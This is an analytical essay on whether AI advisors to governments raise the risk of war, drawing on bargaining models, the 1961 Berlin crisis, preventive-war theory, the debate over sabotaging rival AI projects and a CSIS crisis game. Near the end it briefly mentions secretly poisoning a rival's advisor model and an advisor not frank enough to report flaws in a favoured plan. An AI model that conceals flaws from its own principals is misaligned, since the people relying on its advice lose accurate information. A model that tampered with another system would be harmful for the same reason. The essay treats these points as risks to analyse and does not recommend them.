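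"Our AI has seen through your bluff" is cheap talk in this sense, and any state with an AI programme could say it. Evidence would be more convincing, but B might have to reveal the intercepted message or satellite photograph that its advisor relied on, and A could then close off that source. B therefore has more to lose by explaining itself if it really knows than if it is pretending.

Other models give talk a larger role. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) lets a threatened state look for new allies, build weapons, mobilise or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. Trager finds that, with these options available, diplomatic statements between adversaries can change what each believes about the other's intentions, even if making the statements requires no sacrifice. A resolved state may also keep quiet about its intentions even though speaking would avoid a war.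 For AI advisors, this suggests that B might stay silent about a bluff it had detected, fearing that A would use the warning to prepare.

Trager's result, which concerns intentions, does not contradict Chadefaux's, which concerns a message about what B knows. Talk can carry information when different speakers have different reasons to speak, but in Chadefaux's game the informed B and the ignorant B want the same thing from A.

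### Khrushchev and Berlin

When his son asked why he exaggerated Soviet missile strength, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed about them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. American alarm over a missile gap then convinced him that the bluff had worked. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021) argue in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* that he escalated the Berlin crisis because he thought Americans believed the Soviets were ahead.

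Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, recalled in an interview held by WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters this at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House. The story lasted about three days.

Khrushchev therefore had an early but ambiguous sign that his bluff had failed. A foreign analyst could not easily tell whether McNamara had revealed a secret or made a mistake. The American government was also divided in private, and its official forecast in June still greatly overstated the number of Soviet missiles. In such cases, "B knows" is a simplification. An AI advisor might detect a bluff months before the government as a whole accepts its conclusion, and a rival who learned of that conclusion would still not know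 what B's leaders believed.

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric gave a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia, to make the American position plain. According to extracts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and that, even after a surprise attack, it could do at least as much damage as the Soviets could by striking first. He told his audience to weigh Soviet threats against "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority". Khrushchev was then hosting nearly 5,000 communist party leaders at a congress in Moscow, according to the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*.

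According to Dafoe and colleagues, the Americans also leaked intelligence to NATO units they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. This got around the cheap talk problem, because Khrushchev had more reason to believe what his spies had stolen than what an American official told a business audience. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that Khrushchev had to back down once he learned that American policymakers did not believe him.

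That account probably overstates the message's effect. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August, which stopped the flight of its citizens to the West and removed much of the pressure behind the crisis. American and Soviet tanks still faced each other in Berlin six days after the speech. Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* that the speech was also meant to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. When asked about its effect, he could say only that it had made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

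Khrushchev's error still resembles the one in Chadefaux's model. He knew how few missiles he had, but he did not realize that by the autumn the Americans knew it too.

### How beliefs about beliefs feed on each other

Dafoe and colleagues, who also use Berlin as evidence, begin with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One well-known tactic is to throw your steering wheel out of the window, so the other driver knows that you cannot swerve. The tactic fails if the other driver wrongly thinks you have a spare wheel under the seat and you do not know they think so. You have then given up control of the car without convincing them, because you were mistaken about what they believed.

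Dafoe and colleagues then apply this reasoning to a state's reputation for resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. In the usual explanation, B sees A stand firm and concludes that A is resolved. Dafoe and colleagues add that B, now expecting A to stand firm, becomes less willing to fight. A expects this and becomes more willing to stand firm, which gives B another reason to give way. In their survey experiment on people they call "quasi-elites", higher-order beliefs accounted for between 40% and 70% of the effect of reputation.

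Those percentages come from a survey about imagined crises, so they may not hold for leaders in a real one. The experiment also did not concern AI, but the same feedback could apply to a reputation for good advice. If A's leaders think B's AI can predict their every move, they may become more cautious, and B's leaders may become bolder because they expect that caution. This could happen even if B's advisor were no good. Trouble could start if A privately decided that the advisor was overrated and stood firm, while B still expected A to give way.

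### Whether two rational states can both be optimistic

In Chadefaux's account, states go to war without disagreeing about who would win. Political scientists have separately debated whether such a disagreement can cause war between rational states. The older idea, called mutual optimism, is that states fight when both expect to do well. Fearon attributed rational states' disagreements about who would win to private information. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argued that mutual optimism cannot explain war between rational states because they would learn from each other's willingness to fight.

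They illustrate the point with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. Alice might agree with a 4 because it is better than average. But Bob can reason the same way and agree only with a 4 or higher, in which case Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob reaches the same conclusion, which makes a 5 a bad bet too. The only remaining possibility is a 6 against a 6, where both would tie and still pay the fee, so neither ever plays, whatever they roll.

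Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for war. They assume that the two states began with the same beliefs before receiving any private information, that both know when a war is about to happen, and that either can choose a negotiated settlement instead. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be their chances of winning, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> their shares in a settlement, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> their costs of war. Now average over all the circumstances in which they would fight. Each agrees to fight only if it expects at least as much from war as from the settlement, so on average

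*p*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>

Adding the two inequalities gives *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>. The chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares, so 1 would have to be at least 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible.

Their result that war by mutual optimism is impossible also holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as when leaders ignore unpleasant information or fail to infer anything from the absence of news. A leader's disregard for an AI advisor's bad news therefore doesn't by itself overturn the theorem.

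Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that Fey and Ramsay had assumed their conclusion by letting either state impose a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight. They give an example in which each side has a 0.5 chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives one side only 0.2. That side prefers war, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the other can prevent it just by choosing to negotiate, a veto that real states don't have.

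Slantchev and Tarar explain war as the result of a trade-off between risk and return. Suppose a state that wants to keep its territory faces a dissatisfied opponent that would win a war with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. An offer of 0.6 of the territory would satisfy either type of opponent, while an offer of 0.2 would satisfy only a weak one but let the state keep 0.8. The smaller offer is the better choice for the state if it puts the chance of a strong opponent below two thirds. War then happens when the state is optimistic enough to make the smaller offer and the opponent turns out to be strong and refuses it.

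Fey and Ramsay had anticipated an argument like this. After the refusal, the state knows that its opponent is strong, and it would gladly offer more, so only one side is still optimistic. If the two had a telephone "hot line", one of them would always call with a better offer. In Fey and Ramsay's view, the war happens only because the model does not allow that call.

Slantchev and Tarar answer in two ways. First, one refusal may not be enough to remove the optimism. They add a third, moderately strong type of opponent and give a numerical example in which the state makes only a middling offer after its lowest one is refused. Second, they analyse a game in which the satisfied state can always prevent an attack by reopening talks. It never concedes anything, because it can keep talking forever while the dissatisfied state gets less than it would from fighting. War never happens in that game,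 but only because talks can always prevent an attack, which is not true of real diplomacy.

They also think the comparison with a bet is misleading. Alice would never pretend to have a good roll, because Bob would decline to play and she would gain nothing. But a state in a crisis can gain from pretending to be strong, because its opponent might concede. Agreeing to bet is therefore reliable evidence of a good roll, while a threat to fight could be a bluff.

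Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, later studied models in which either side can start a war and concluded that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war in those models. By then, the dispute was partly about definitions. Slantchev and Tarar call a state optimistic if, when it makes its offer, it thinks its opponent is probably weak, whereas Fey and Ramsay require both sides to expect to do well at the moment the fighting starts.

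Slantchev and Tarar's model is more useful than Fey and Ramsay's for judging the risk from hidden AI advisors, because it includes bluffing and does not let a state cancel its rival's attack. But Fey and Ramsay were right that a rational state should treat its rival's confidence as evidence.

### More rounds of bargaining

The hot line objection also applies to Chadefaux's model. When B refuses the demand for 0.6, A learns that B knows, and A would then willingly lower its demand to 0.4. Chadefaux therefore extends the model to two rounds and then to an unlimited number, and finds that further offers do not guarantee peace.

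In the extended version, B can have many degrees of suspicion, which suits an AI advisor that reports the probability of a bluff. For example, the advisor might tell B's leaders that A is almost certainly weak, that the chances are even, or that A is probably strong. A weak A opens with a high demand, which B accepts if it has heard that A is probably strong. If B refuses, A could guarantee peace by asking in the second round for only what a weak state deserves. But if A thinks B is unlikely to be almost sure of its weakness, A does better by lowering its demand only enough to satisfy a B that thinks the chances are even. A B that is almost sure A is weak then receives a second excessive demand and fights.

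Allowing unlimited rounds does not solve this, because B will not wait indefinitely. With the numbers used earlier, B can get 0.6 by fighting a weak A now, and the best settlement A could credibly offer later would leave B with 0.8. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, B will wait two rounds at most, because a third would reduce the 0.8 to 0.58, which is less than the 0.6 from fighting now. A weak A that tries to work down through several levels of suspicion will therefore run out of time.

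Extra rounds of bargaining can still help. A learns something from each refusal, and Chadefaux proves the two-round result only under a condition on how likely the different degrees of suspicion are. A crisis that allows several offers should be safer than one that begins with an ultimatum, although A has an incentive to use some of those offers to keep bluffing.

### What changes when nobody knows how good the advisors are

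Fey and Ramsay's theorem allows for almost any private information, including information about AI advisors, so uncertainty about advisor quality does not by itself invalidate it. Suppose both states started with the same beliefs about how often such advisors are right, and each then learned something about its own. They would still reason like Alice and Bob, and would not fight out of mutual optimism.

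The assumption that both states started with the same beliefs is the most likely to fail. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that rational states can fight if their starting beliefs differ for reasons other than information. States could form a common view of artillery from its record in many wars, but they have no such record for AI advisors in major crises. Each state may instead judge its rival's advisors based on faith in its own companies or contempt for the rival's political system.

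In the dice game, suppose Alice is convinced that Bob cannot read his die properly, and Bob thinks the same of her, although both can. Alice now learns nothing from Bob's willingness to play, so she agrees whenever she has a 4 or better, and Bob does the same. They play a quarter of the time, and when they do, each loses the fee on average. Like Alice, a state that thinks its rival is badly advised would learn nothing from the rival's willingness to fight.

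Fey and Ramsay also assume that no state is completely certain of something false. German cryptographers came close to violating this assumption when they ruled out the possibility that the Allies were regularly reading Enigma. A state that was wrongly certain that no AI could predict its leader's decisions would be in the same position. Fey and Ramsay show that war by mutual optimism can occur when the assumption fails.

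Chadefaux's model assumes that A does not know whether B has detected its weakness, but does know the probability, *d*, that B has. If B's advisors were hidden, A would have to guess *d*. Uncertainty about *d* does not change a rational A's decision, because only its average estimate matters. A weak A that thinks *d* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 should bluff just as if it knew *d* was 0.3. But if its average estimate is too low, A will bluff too often.

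B also has to guess what A thinks of B's advisors, because the meaning of a high demand depends on it. If A respects them, a weak A will not risk a bluff, so a demand for 0.6 shows that A is strong. If A has a low opinion of them, a weak A will make the same demand. Suppose an ignorant B believes that A has a low opinion of its advisors, and thinks there is a 60% chance that A is weak. B expects 0.44 from war and only 0.4 from giving in, so it fights. If A in fact respects B's advisors, only a strong A would have made the demand, and B has started a war that it will probably lose.

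## Perceived windows of opportunity and vulnerability

In the wars considered so far, a state misjudges how strong or how well informed its rival is today. States also go to war because of how strong they expect a rival to become. Forecasts of a rival's AI advisors next year are harder to check than estimates of its current ones, and they can cause a war between two states that agree about who would win now.

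In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera describes a window of opportunity as a period in which a state believes it holds an advantage that will fade, and a window of vulnerability as one in which it believes a rival holds, or will soon hold, an advantage over it. German generals saw both in 1914. They expected Russia's army and railways to become too strong to beat by about 1917, and some of them wanted to fight while Germany could still win. Van Evera argues that leaders' beliefs about power, which are often wrong, explain more wars than the actual balance of power does.

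### Why an expected power shift can cause war

A power shift is an expected change in the two sides' chances of winning a war. Fearon showed that it can cause war even when neither side has secrets or false beliefs. The rising state would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept more than it fears a later attack. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same mechanism behind several other explanations of war.

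Suppose A and B dispute a prize, such as the revenue from a territory, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war today with probability *p*, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. Leaving out the costs of war for now, fighting is worth 2*p* to A. If A waits, its chance falls by *s*, the size of the shift, and in the second period B will concede only *p* − *s*. The most B can offer in the first period is the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p* − *s*, and A fights even if B offers everything now when

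2*p* > 1 + *p* − *s*, or *s* > 1 − *p*

If A accepts peace, it gains at most 1 − *p* today (the whole prize instead of the share it would win on average by fighting) and loses *s* tomorrow. If *p* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.4, war is worth 1.4 to A over the two periods and peace at most 1.3. B could close the gap by promising A an extra 0.1 in the second period, and it would rather give that up than fight if war would do it any harm. But A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

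Now suppose A is unsure whether the shift will happen. It thinks B's next AI advisors will either reduce A's chance of winning by 0.4 or make no difference. A then fights if its expected loss exceeds 0.3, that is, if it thinks the shift is more than 75% likely.

| A's estimate that the shift will happen | Expected shift | Most A can get by waiting | What A expects from fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
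| 25% | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.40 | Peace |
| 50% | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.40 | Peace |
| 75% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.40 | A is indifferent |
| 85% | 0.34 | 1.36 | 1.40 | War |
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.40 | War |

Overestimating a rival's advisors can thus cause a war that would otherwise not happen. If A's analysts privately think the shift is 60% likely but report 80%, for the same reasons that American analysts inflated the missile gap, A's estimate of the expected shift rises from 0.24 to 0.32 and A attacks. In the earlier one-period example, the same kind of error only made A too generous.

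Whether A attacks depends on when it thinks B's good advisors arrive. A is most likely to attack when it thinks B is badly advised now and will soon be very well advised. If A instead overrates the advisors B already has, it lowers its estimate of its own chance of winning today, say from 0.7 to 0.5. To attack, it would then need to fear that this chance will fall by more than 0.5, which is impossible because it cannot fall below zero. So A stays at peace.

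When war is costly, a larger shift is needed to cause it. If fighting costs each side 0.1, the smallest shift that causes war is between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how well A could bargain in the second period, so a feared shift of 0.4 might not be enough to cause war.

### When A cannot see what B is building

In the example B becomes stronger without choosing to, but states often choose whether to build what would make them stronger. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the outcome depends on whether A can see this choice. If A can see it perfectly, peace prevails, because B knows that A would attack if it started to build, and so does not start. If A cannot see it, B is tempted to build in secret and present A with the result. A knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that B is building.

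Take the numbers above and suppose that A starts out thinking there is an even chance that B is building a transformative advisor. A spy whose reports are right 70% of the time says that B is. A now puts the chance at 70% and keeps the peace. If the spy's reports are right 80% of the time, the same report takes A to 80% and it attacks, and one in five such attacks hits a B that was building nothing. Somewhat better intelligence therefore makes war more likely here, although perfect intelligence would have deterred B from building in the first place. (The example takes A's initial suspicion as given. In the full model it depends on how willing B is to run the risk.)

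Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch one against a rival that is not arming. If attacking brings few losses and works well, the state will attack on weak evidence, so the rival seldom dares to arm, and more of the state's suspicions are false. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

AI is more like a hidden military capability than a visible one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

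The peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's result may also not apply to AI advisors, even if A could see everything. Threats can deter a government from building a bomb because the bomb has one use. But much of the progress in AI advisors comes from companies that sell the same models to banks and hospitals, and B is unlikely to stop them from improving their products just to reassure A about B's generals. The shift in power is therefore more like economic growth, which continues whether or not a rival threatens war.

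### Underestimation and the theory of easy victory

A state that underrates its rival's advisors may see a window of opportunity. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often begin wars expecting a rapid and fairly easy victory, based partly on a new technology they believe they mastered first. In 1914 Germany's railways and arms industry encouraged its leaders to think they could beat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Hitler's success against France in 1940 led him to expect another quick victory in the Soviet Union, and he sent troops there without winter coats. Brookings also cites American faith in helicopters and bombing in Vietnam and in precision weapons in Iraq, and suggests that Putin expected Ukraine in 2022 to be almost as easy as Crimea in 2014.

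An AI advisor could supply a theory of this kind. It might propose a plan that looks brilliant, and A's leaders might assume that B's poor advisors will not anticipate it. They would also want to act soon, because they would expect B to get better advisors. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6, but A believes that it is 0.8 now and will drop to 0.5 once B catches up. The expected drop of 0.3 exceeds 1 − 0.8, so A attacks even if B offers it everything in the first period. A values war at 1.6, but it is really worth 1.2. In the one-period example, A's belief that it would win with probability 0.8 prevented a deal only because B disagreed. Here B could not concede enough to avoid war even if it shared A's beliefs.

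Brookings' list includes only wars that happened, most of which went badly for the attacker. It leaves out leaders who had a theory of easy victory but stayed at peace, so it cannot show how often such theories lead to war. Some of the theories were right, as Germany's was in France in 1940. A good AI advisor should also be able to spot a bad theory of victory, including one its own government likes. The danger comes from an advisor that can produce an attractive plan but is not good enough to find its flaws, or not frank enough to report them.

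### How likely preventive war is

The most direct study of the question is about AGI rather than AI advisors. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applies it to three scenarios for how such a war might start. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

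The two-period example suggests one reason for that asymmetry. The condition for war is a shift greater than 1 − *p*, so strong states meet it more easily than weak ones. A state with a 0.9 chance of winning would fight to avoid a drop of more than 0.1 in that chance. A state with a chance below 0.5 would never fight in this model, because it cannot lose enough by waiting. The state with the better AI may therefore be more dangerous than the state that fears it, at least until it loses its lead.

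If Burdette and Demelash are right about AGI, the risk from AI advisors alone should be even lower, because advice would probably shift the balance of power less than AGI would. A state would also struggle to keep a monopoly on good advice when capable models are available to almost everyone.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the risks of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* likewise warns of extreme reactions from a side that "rightly or wrongly" thinks it is losing. So far, few leaders seem to think this way. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest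 that Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Chinese leaders might change their minds if they believed reports that American companies are holding back far stronger models.

### Evidence from crisis games

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised on a crisis during the development of AGI. Those who thought the first state to develop AGI would have an advantage urged a more aggressive response. The theory of windows predicts this, but people who favour tough policies may also be more inclined to believe in such an advantage.

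A 2023 CSIS experiment dealt with this problem by assigning players at random. Its 29 players, who all had at least ten years of experience in national security, played the leaders of Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple, another nuclear-armed state. Every player received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but only those in half of the experimental conditions were told how far Purple had built AI into its security institutions. The organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so that it struck Green's ally in the second round and Green itself in the third.

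In the first round, before any fighting, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how forcefully they responded. Players who did not know about Purple's AI more often chose moderately forceful steps to test it (about 60% of their choices, against 36% in the other group) and less often chose very mild ones. They also wanted more diplomatic contact to reduce the uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

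Players' responses differed significantly only in the third round, after Purple's large attack. Those who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out. Those who did not know hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". CSIS concluded that not knowing about a rival's AI increases the risk of escalation once states are fighting.

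The CSIS experiment is weak evidence that doubt about a rival's AI matters. CSIS reported six main comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The experiment also tested only the effect of uncertainty about the AI that Purple already had. Nobody told the players that Purple's AI was about to improve, so they had no reason to attack first, and the game could not show whether fear of a future advisor would have led them to.

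### The dispute over sabotaging AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the fear of a power shift could keep the peace. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, by means ranging from secretly degrading a training run to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each state would foresee this and refrain from racing for supremacy. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

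In Debs and Monteiro's terms, this is the visible case, where the threat of attack deters the rival from building. Deterrence works here only if states can see what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the same point and adds that each side must also be able to sabotage the other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

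RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied to the proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They objected, in Mazarr's later summary, that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had come, each side would study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

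Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither had a reason to strike first. The new arrangement would require both sides to be ready to do so.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney agrees that there is no clear line but thinks a vague threat can still deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, so it is more careful. A state could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits are and leave time to negotiate. This answer is reasonable if the rival understands why the sabotage happened. It is less convincing if a state attacks over something its rival was not actually doing, since the rival would not know what to stop.

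Delaney puts rough odds on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur: a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then act forcefully enough to delay American progress by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show that sabotage would restrain the leader only if several uncertain steps all happened.

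Root (2026) is less sceptical that sabotage would happen. In the game-theory model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although shared dangers such as misuse of the technology could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether the argument applies to advice

This dispute is about a technology that might decide who runs the world. An AI advisor is much less consequential, and several features of advice make a preventive attack on it less likely.

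A state with nuclear weapons could still retaliate against a rival whose leaders received perfect advice from AI. Much of the fear of superintelligence is instead that it could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or build a perfect defence against them, and even this is doubtful. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make a reliable disarming strike possible, because nobody could test such a complicated operation in advance and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Mazarr also lists strategic decision-making among the areas that are too complex and too subject to chance for vastly more intelligent AI to bring proportionate gains.

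But a partial shift in power can also cause a war. A might worry about losing a contest over an island in which neither side uses nuclear weapons, and good advice could matter more there. Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even so, with *p* at 0.7, A would have to hold the extreme belief that B's advisors will reduce A's chance of winning by 30 percentage points in the next period. Codebreaking may have had effects that large in some battles, but better forecasts seem unlikely to have them over a whole war.

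A smaller shift would be enough to make A fight if it lasted a long time. Suppose B's advantage lasts *k* times as long as the period before it begins, and B uses it only to bargain harder. A then loses *s* in each of those *k* periods and fights when its total loss, *ks*, exceeds 1 − *p*.

| How long B's advantage lasts, compared with the time before it begins | Smallest shift that causes war when *p* is 0.7 |
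|---|---|
| Half as long | 0.6 |
| As long | 0.3 |
| Three times as long | 0.1 |
| Ten times as long | 0.03 |

If a lead in AI lasts only months, as most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models suggest, A has little to fear from waiting. Delaney notes that the lagging state might copy the leader's progress quickly or steal its model weights, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The danger is also smaller than the last row of the table implies, because that row leaves out the losses from war. With a lasting shift of 0.04, A gains only a tenth of one period's prize by fighting, and it would lose more than that in almost any war.

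This reassurance has two problems. First, A can download B's model but not B's secret files or the habits of B's leaders, so a lead in advisor quality could outlast a lead in models by years. Second, a short lead gives B a reason to act quickly, because B could seize something that it would keep long after the lead had gone. If the two sides are normally even and the prize lasts two periods, B would need a temporary chance of winning above 0.75 to prefer war to every possible deal, again ignoring the costs of war. If the winner keeps the prize for five periods, anything above 0.6 is enough.

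Sabotage is also a poor way to deprive a rival of its AI advisors. An attack on the data centres that train B's models could delay the next model but would leave the present one working. A finished model is a set of files that B can copy to many protected sites, and running it for a few hundred officials takes a tiny fraction of the computers needed to train it. Since preventive attacks on advisors would achieve so little, Debs and Monteiro's reasoning suggests that states would seldom launch them on weak evidence.

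A state may go to war over a power shift even if it cannot destroy the source of that shift. In 1914 Germany had no plan to stop Russia from building railways, but it could try to win the war before they were finished. Similarly, if A cannot remove B's advisors, it might still attack to seize the disputed territory while it thinks it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a similar worry about superintelligence in *Against racing to AGI*. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, they warn, deterrence would depend solely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

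A might try to corrupt B's advisors instead of destroying them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "model poisoning", or secretly tampering with a model, as a possible form of sabotage. A state that poisons its rival's advisor may then face leaders who are confidently wrong. Some players in the CSIS game saw a similar risk in cutting communications, which they feared would deprive Purple's AI of new information and make bad algorithms worse.

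Finally, an AI advisor looks like an office tool. Vaynman and Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' volume, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, unlike nuclear technology with its distinctive facilities. The software that summarises cables for a foreign minister may be the same product that summarises contracts for a law firm. A rival's use of an AI advisor involves no test flight or launch site that could start a panic, and is unlikely to lead a government to mobilise.

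This makes a sudden scare less likely, but A could not dismiss one if it began. The Soviet cybernetics scare reached the White House before a panel of experts had examined it, but President Kennedy asked for a second opinion rather than ordering an attack. A government alarmed by a rival's AI advisors can also improve its own, which is cheaper than going to war.

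## Whether a state's own AI could judge the rival's

An obvious reply to the objection is that a state with an excellent AI advisor could ask it how good the rival's advisors are. If AI can estimate troop strength from satellite images, perhaps it can also estimate the quality of B's advice from B's behaviour. The objection needs that reply to fail, and it needs four other things to be true as well:

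1. Good AI advisors reduce errors about ordinary facts, such as military strength and resolve.
2. The quality of a state's advisors is private information.
3. Beliefs about a rival's advisors change what a state does.
4. A state's own advisor cannot settle how good the rival's are, because the rival works to mislead it.
5. The error that remains is large enough to matter.

Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier claims are true, should give the whole argument only about a 33% chance.

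The safest claim is that the quality of a rival's AI advisors is known only to the rival, because outsiders can learn something about its model but little about its data, its organisation or how its leaders respond to advice.

The bargaining models imply that beliefs about a rival's advisors change decisions, but there is less evidence for this. In the CSIS crisis game, players who knew about the rival's AI behaved significantly differently only after a large attack.

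The claim that good advisors reduce ordinary errors rests mostly on argument, because nobody has measured whether governments with AI advisors misjudge their rivals less often. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, expects that better inferences about a rival would help deterrence, but only if the algorithms are reliable and the data unbiased.

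### AI as a tool for deception

Edward Geist doubts that AI will make rivals easier to see. In Lonergan's summary, AI may improve military deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine". Geist finds this reassuring because an attacker that cannot locate its enemy's nuclear weapons cannot destroy them in a first strike, so deterrence holds. If Geist is right, AI advisors would not remove the old misperceptions, and the objection would add little.

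Geist's argument also exposes a tension in the objection, which requires A's advisor to see through deception about missiles but not about advisors. That is possible, since missiles are harder to lie about. A missile brigade needs trucks, fuel and radio traffic, so it is hard to hide and expensive to fake. B's president can read or ignore the AI's forecasts and leave almost no physical trace, and a handful of officials could spread a false story about it. But the difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as AI gets better at deception generally.

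Successful deception does not always cause misperception. Suppose A thinks B's advisors are equally likely to be excellent or poor, and A's own AI classifies them correctly 80% of the time. If it reports that they are poor, A should still see a 20% chance that they are excellent. Now suppose that a B with excellent advisors can hide the evidence half the time, which makes A's AI report that they are poor. If A takes this into account, the same report should leave it seeing a 43% chance that they are excellent, so A has learned very little. A report that they are excellent is still informative, because it is right 67% of the time.

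If A allows for B's deception, A is uncertain but not mistaken. A makes a mistake if it underestimates how often B hides the evidence and keeps trusting the reassuring report. Chinese planners, at least, seem to expect such deception. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the PLA has recently used wargames to prepare for battles in which the two sides' AIs "work to distort each others' reality".

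### Rating a stronger player

A weak judge can rate a strong player if it has enough results. Chess federations do this with a formula that ignores how anyone plays. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points, and those who do worse lose them. A clerk who had never played chess could rate the world champion this way.

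Rival states face each other too rarely to compare their AI advisors the way chess ratings compare players. By the same kind of calculation that gave 180 calls for testing a state's own advisor, it would take about 100 chess games, assuming no draws, to show that a player with a 100-point rating lead is the better one. States have a few serious crises in a decade, and the results depend on armies and stakes as well as advice, so a win doesn't by itself show which side had the better advisor.

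B's good results are better evidence about the quality of its advice than its bad results, because a state can fake incompetence but not skill. If B handles several disputes brilliantly, A can be fairly sure that B is getting good advice, though A may not know whether it comes from an AI. If B handles them clumsily, it may be badly advised, or it may be ignoring good advice in small disputes so that A will underrate it in a large one. Few governments would sacrifice much to mislead a rival in this way.

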